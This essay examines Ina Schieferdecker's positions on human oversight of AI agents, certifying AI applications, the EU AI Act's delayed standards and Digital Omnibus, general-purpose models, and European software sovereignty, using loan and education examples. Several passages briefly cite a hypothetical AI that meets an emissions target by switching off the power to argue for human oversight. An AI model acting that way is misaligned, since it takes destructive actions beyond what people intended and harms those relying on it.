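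Schieferdecker doesn't discuss this case directly, but the chapter contains most of an answer. She writes that people need not control every action of an agent, but they must be able to define what it may do, assess its results on the basis of "independent evidence", decide on trade-offs and take responsibility. Trustworthiness then depends on a chain from the specification through tests and proofs to a person who answers for the result. She also wants the process to be open to inspection, including the sources and tools an agent used, because checking the final product is not enough.

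She doesn't define "independent", although much depends on its meaning. A sensible reading is that the evidence should not come from the same source as the possible mistake. A clerk who works out the €1,050 case by hand from the bank's rule provides such evidence. A second agent that sees the rule but not the code might provide it too, unless the rule is ambiguous and both agents read it the same way. *Agentic AI for Software* (2025) predicts that AI will do much of the checking of AI-generated code because there will be so much code to check. Schieferdecker's chapter allows for that, and even for automated approvals, as long as human judgment remains part of the chain.

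The policy brief she co-signed two months earlier is stricter. It calls for mandatory code reviews by qualified developers and, especially in safety-critical applications, final approval by experts. It also calls for wider tests, including property-based testing, in which a program generates many inputs and checks that a general rule holds for all of them. Reviewing all the code seems hard to reconcile with her worry about the bottleneck, and if reviewers do skim, the chapter's approach seems better. A bank's experts would probably achieve more by writing thirty careful test cases before the agent starts than by scrolling through ten thousand lines of code afterwards. Those test cases would still miss the translator's problem, which lies in the rule itself.

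### Can AI only combine existing ideas?

Schieferdecker, who argues for human oversight, takes a modest view of what AI can do. In the Steffen interview, she gave it top marks for logical games, knowledge games and medical image analysis, but said that it cannot generate original ideas because it is "only capable of combining existing ideas", and that it can't cope with unexpected situations as people can. She thought it unlikely to replicate human intelligence fully and proposed calling it "technical intelligence" instead. She also said that theories of computation give good reasons why AI will not become general, but she didn't name the theories or the reasons.

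Even if Schieferdecker is right that AI only combines existing ideas, that doesn't mean AI can't produce anything original. People also build most of their new ideas out of old ones, so her claim does little to distinguish AI from its users. A mathematical proof, for example, can be original even if it uses only known techniques, as long as nobody had combined them in that way before.

Her doubts about general AI are harder to judge, because she doesn't name the theory behind them and readers can't check it. She also told Steffen that AI does best where there are clear rules or a lot of data. Success in such fields doesn't show whether AI can handle a strike at a power station or a customer whose papers burned in a fire.

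However, even an original AI would need oversight, because an inventive system would find more ways to cut emissions that nobody had thought to forbid. A perfect oracle wouldn't remove the need either. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof, comes close to being one, but a person still has to make sure that the statement it checks is the one mathematicians meant.

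## What does she want certified, and how does she judge the EU AI Act?

In the interview with Steffen, Schieferdecker raises the possibility of certifying the impact of a particular application. In her 2026 chapter, she wants Europe to build facilities for testing and certifying new development methods. She has not set out what a certificate for AI should cover, but she has said more about the rules that such certificates would rest on, from the 2019 ethics guidelines to the EU AI Act.

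### From guidelines to a law

Her 2020 chapter on responsible software engineering reviews three sets of principles. A European Commission expert group asked developers to respect human autonomy, prevent harm, act fairly and make their systems explainable. It also asked them to admit where these aims conflict and to take precautions in proportion to the risk. AI4People, a forum of EU institutions, companies, civil society and media, wanted developers to make ethics part of their normal practice. The Algo.Rules, from the Berlin think tank iRights.Lab, are the most practical of the three. One of their nine rules requires security tests before and during use, and another lets people complain and ask for an explanation when a system makes a questionable decision about them.

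Under that last rule, the translator whose loan applications keep going to the clerk could ask the bank why, but the bank didn't have to follow the rule. Schieferdecker warned that all three initiatives "remain ineffective" unless people put them into practice well and in time. She didn't say who should check this, and none of the passages she quotes mentions certification. A certifier could have done little with them anyway, since a bank can't tell from the word "fairness" alone what evidence to provide.

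In December 2019, Abbany asked her when Europe would have enforceable laws. She replied that nobody could decide something today and expect everything to be different tomorrow, but she hoped Germany would use its EU presidency in the second half of 2020 to turn "the rules on paper into something real and useable". The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Her department supported it, though she didn't tell Steffen how. She left the ministry a year before the EU published the final text.

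She views the Act favourably overall. She told Steffen that "the direction is right", that she appreciates the risk-based approach, and that the Act deals correctly with how critical different systems are. She objects that important technical details are still open, so different parts of Europe could arrive at different solutions, which might make it harder to scale AI products across the continent. She also doubted that the details strike the best balance between innovation and risk, and she didn't want national regulation to stifle new systems.

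### How much is still open in late 2026?

Her complaint about the details has held up well. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but leaves European standards bodies to define "appropriate". If a company follows one of their harmonised standards, authorities must presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

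They published one harmonised standard in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI, not the AI products themselves. The maker of the loan model could use the standard to show that it works in an orderly way, but would still have no agreed figure for how accurate the model must be.

The EU responded by postponing the deadlines through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The first bans have applied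 since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time. Raposo's underlying complaint is that the Act overregulates, which goes further than anything Schieferdecker told Steffen. Her remarks suggest that the main problem is missing standards. If so, the extra time is useful, provided the standards bodies finish before December 2027.

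It is too early to tell whether she was right about diverging solutions, because most of the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Act applies directly in every member state, but national authorities enforce much of it. Suppose the German authority accepts one overall accuracy figure for the loan model, while the Austrian authority wants a separate figure for freelancers. The maker would then need two sets of evidence for the same program. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, told the Bundestag that the organisation and staffing of market surveillance would help determine how Germany compares with other member states. The association has an interest in light enforcement, but its point makes her worry plausible.

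Schieferdecker adds in her 2026 chapter that the Act is not "a complete governance model" for software development by AI agents. A company may comply with the law and still be unable to trace a requirement through an agent's action and the resulting code to a test. She wants engineers to build the controls for this themselves, and does not ask the EU to add them to the Act.

### Certify the use or the technology?

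Her more basic doubt is whether the Act regulates the right thing. She told Steffen that regulators should look at the services a system offers, because impact comes from how people use an application and "not from the potential of a technology". She argued that only the application allows a real impact assessment, and this is what she wanted "possibly certified".

Taken literally, her sentence means that the certificate would cover the impact assessment. An outside body would confirm that the bank had properly examined how its loan decisions affect applicants, including freelancers. She could also have meant a certificate for the application itself, and the text was edited too heavily for us to decide from the grammar of one sentence. The word "possibly" also leaves open which applications would need a certificate and who would issue it.

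Her education example shows why it matters so much how a model is used. Suppose the same language model helps one student learn and also assesses entire universities. It scores essays by non-native speakers two points out of 100 too low, and it also makes random errors of about ten points either way.

A student who uses the model to improve a draft will mostly notice the random errors. She can ignore a bad comment or ask her lecturer, and a bias of two points hardly matters to her. Suppose a ministry uses the model to mark 10,000 essays from each university and funds the universities according to their averages. The random errors almost cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about 0.1 points, but the bias remains. If 40 percent of the students at one university are non-native speakers and 10 percent at another, the first university's average falls by 0.8 points and the second's by 0.2. The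 gap of 0.6 points is six times the random uncertainty and could easily change the ranking.

So the two uses need different tests. A tester would check whether individual comments are helpful for the student, but would have to compare the model's errors between groups of students for the ministry. A certificate that only called the model "suitable for education" would be of little use to either.

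Schieferdecker said she was "not sure" that the Act takes applications into account, but to a large extent it does. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, defines high-risk systems mostly by their uses, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who can get a loan. Her doubt may partly reflect an early version of the Act, since the summary she cites is dated 2021.

However, her doubt is justified in at least two cases, one of which is her own university example. The Commission's description covers AI in education that may determine someone's access to education or the course of their career. That clearly includes AI that marks students' exams, but it might not include AI that ranks universities by their publications and budgets, even though such a ranking could affect thousands of people.

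The loan program provides the other. The Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people, so the loan program is probably outside the Act while the bank uses its 35 percent rule. If the bank replaces the rule with a trained model, the program will probably become a high-risk system, even though the bank uses it for the same decisions. The distinction is reasonable, because a trained model is harder to check. But the translator may have the same trouble with both versions, and if impact comes from the application, both deserve an impact assessment.

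### Models without a fixed purpose

Steffen raised the hardest case for this approach, ChatGPT, which she said is so generic that it is hard to define what it can support. Schieferdecker replied that ChatGPT is "a text processor and question-answer machine" and that text processing carries relatively little risk, much like library research on a larger scale. She then turned to the education example, which shows how to judge a known use but not how to handle unknown ones.

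Her approach works when a bank builds a loan assistant on top of a language model, because the bank knows the purpose and can test for it. It works less well when someone asks a chatbot about a rental contract and then about the dose of a medicine, because nobody has defined an application to assess. A fault in the model also reaches every product built on it. If a thousand companies assess only their own applications, each has to find the fault for itself, and many of them can't look inside the model.

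Software testers have long handled a similar problem by testing components before the whole system. The same could work here. The developer would check the model for faults that would matter in almost any use, and each company would then assess its own application. The Act does something like this. According to the European Parliament briefing, it regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Regulating models by their capabilities is closer to regulating "the potential of a technology", which Schieferdecker considers the wrong starting point, but it fills a gap that her approach leaves.

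Standards for this part are even further behind. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. It refers companies to a code of practice, which doesn't give them the presumption of conformity.

Her comparison with library research is also out of date. Her own 2026 chapter describes agents that modify files, use software tools and act on the results, whereas a library only provides the books.

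### Worked-out proposals by others

Other German-speaking experts have described certification in much more detail. Their proposals help show what Schieferdecker left open, but there is no evidence that she endorses them.

Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, in *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* ("Certification of AI systems"), a 2020 paper from Plattform Lernende Systeme, make the need for certification depend on how critical a system is in its context of use. Their examples, from low to high criticality, are:

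| Measure | Example |
| --- | --- |
| No certification needed | Spam filters, plagiarism detection |
| Certification by an independent body | Allocating university places |
| Certification by a state body | Credit scoring by companies with great market power |
| Official approval | Self-driving cars on public roads |
| Ban or restriction | Remote biometric identification |

They want a system certified before it goes on the market, with more thorough checks for more critical uses. If the system keeps learning during use, the certifier should recertify it regularly.

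Plagiarism detection is a doubtful example. It is fairly harmless if a lecturer uses it to decide which essays to reread, but not if a university expels students based on its results. By the paper's logic, the second use should be further down the table.

The paper counts a check as certification only if an independent third party carries it out. The AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, but providers can do it themselves for most of the systems on its list of sensitive uses, including those for credit scoring and exam marking. The maker of the loan model could therefore comply fully without an outside body examining the model. Schieferdecker's phrase "possibly certified" is compatible with both third-party certification and self-assessment.

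In a later paper, *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* ("Criticality of AI systems in their respective contexts of use"), Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel respond to the Commission's 2021 proposal. They judge criticality by how much harm a system could do and how much freedom people have to avoid or correct its decisions. This fits Schieferdecker's education example, since the student can close the program but a university can't opt out of the ministry's ranking. Like her, they stress that the same system can be harmless in one context and highly critical in another. They therefore prefer case-by-case assessment to the Commission's proposed list of areas that always count as high-risk.

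Assessing each application individually would catch the university ranking that a list might miss, but it would also give national authorities many more decisions to disagree about. Schieferdecker wants regulators to look closely at each application and wants the same solutions to work throughout Europe. She can have both only if the authorities share an assessment method, which depends on the missing standards.

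A group in Austria has proposed such a method, at least for the technical part. TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, uses the term "functional trustworthiness" for everything that depends directly on the function a model has learned. It considers human oversight and record-keeping important, but ranks them below the statistical quality of that function. In a 2023 paper, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms argued that a provider should describe precisely where its system will be used, set a minimum performance based on the risk, and test the system on independent random samples from that area of use. TÜV AUSTRIA's 2025 audit catalogue combines such tests with checks on secure software development, ethics and data protection.

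This would give "verified" a measurable meaning, and it starts from the application, as Schieferdecker wants. A tester must know which applicants the bank will serve before drawing a random sample of loan applications. This requirement makes the method hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

Its order of priorities is less convincing. In Schieferdecker's example, an AI meets its emissions target by switching off the power. Such an AI could have excellent statistical quality, and the only protection would be an engineer who could stop it. Certifiers should therefore treat oversight as no less important than statistical quality wherever people may have set the wrong target.

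### Public control without a moratorium

Schieferdecker's wider policy is mostly about who owns AI. She told Steffen that AI, including open models and training data, should become part of the "digital commons", along with open data, open educational resources and a "Digital Agora", a public online space that companies don't control. She compared today's large AI companies with the old telecommunications monopolies, some of which governments eventually broke up. In her view, either public money has to pay for language models that are good enough, or someone has to correct the market.

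She also wants "the machinery of strong AI" to be under public control. She mainly describes giving people outside the companies access, so that they can use the machinery and analyse the systems. She adds that technical associations should monitor the effects on society, and she hopes the UN will play a role. Being able to inspect a model would not give the public the power to stop its release. However, she compares AI with electricity and transport, where authorities can shut down a power plant or ground an aircraft, which suggests stronger powers than she spells out.

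She opposes a moratorium on AI because "developments will continue regardless". This is a good argument against one country or company stopping alone, but a weaker one against a pause that the main developers agree on and can check, since such a pause would be meant to stop the others too.

Her call for an international discussion of red lines for autonomous weapons could face the same objection, since weapons development will also continue regardless. But her position is consistent if the red lines are meant to restrict uses and not the underlying technology, which is also how she thinks about the AI Act. She didn't say where the lines should be, and the Act can't provide them because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

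### European sovereignty

Schieferdecker told Steffen that Germany lacks a clear vision for AI, and that Europe has to find its own way if it wants to set standards or reject systems that violate privacy. In her 2026 chapter, she extends this argument to software development and defines digital sovereignty as the ability to understand, assess, shape and, where necessary, change critical digital systems. This definition doesn't require complete independence from foreign suppliers.

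Her main concern is what she calls "software production lock-in", in which a customer becomes tied to a provider's means of producing software rather than, as in ordinary lock-in, to a finished product. Suppose the bank has AI agents from one provider write and maintain its loan program. Over the years, it adapts its instructions, tests and records to those agents, and its staff learn to work with them. The bank owns the code but can hardly change it without that provider. If the provider doubles its prices, the bank has to pay or rebuild the way it makes software.

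To prevent this, she recommends open standards and interfaces, European benchmarks and testing facilities, open-source software, and better training for engineers. She doesn't think Europe has to build every large model itself, which is realistic given the investment she says such models need. She also concedes that "sovereignty" can be a political slogan with no investment behind it. The Commission presented a package on technological sovereignty in June 2026, and she calls it an open question whether the current momentum will reduce Europe's dependence.

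Her second mention of certification is part of this plan. She wants universities, companies and public bodies to share facilities where they can develop agentic methods, test them and have them certified. Certifying methods is closer to certifying a process than to the certified impact assessment she mentioned to Steffen. It could work against her aim if a certificate covered only development with one provider's agents. The bank would then need a new certificate whenever it switched providers, which would give it another reason to stay.
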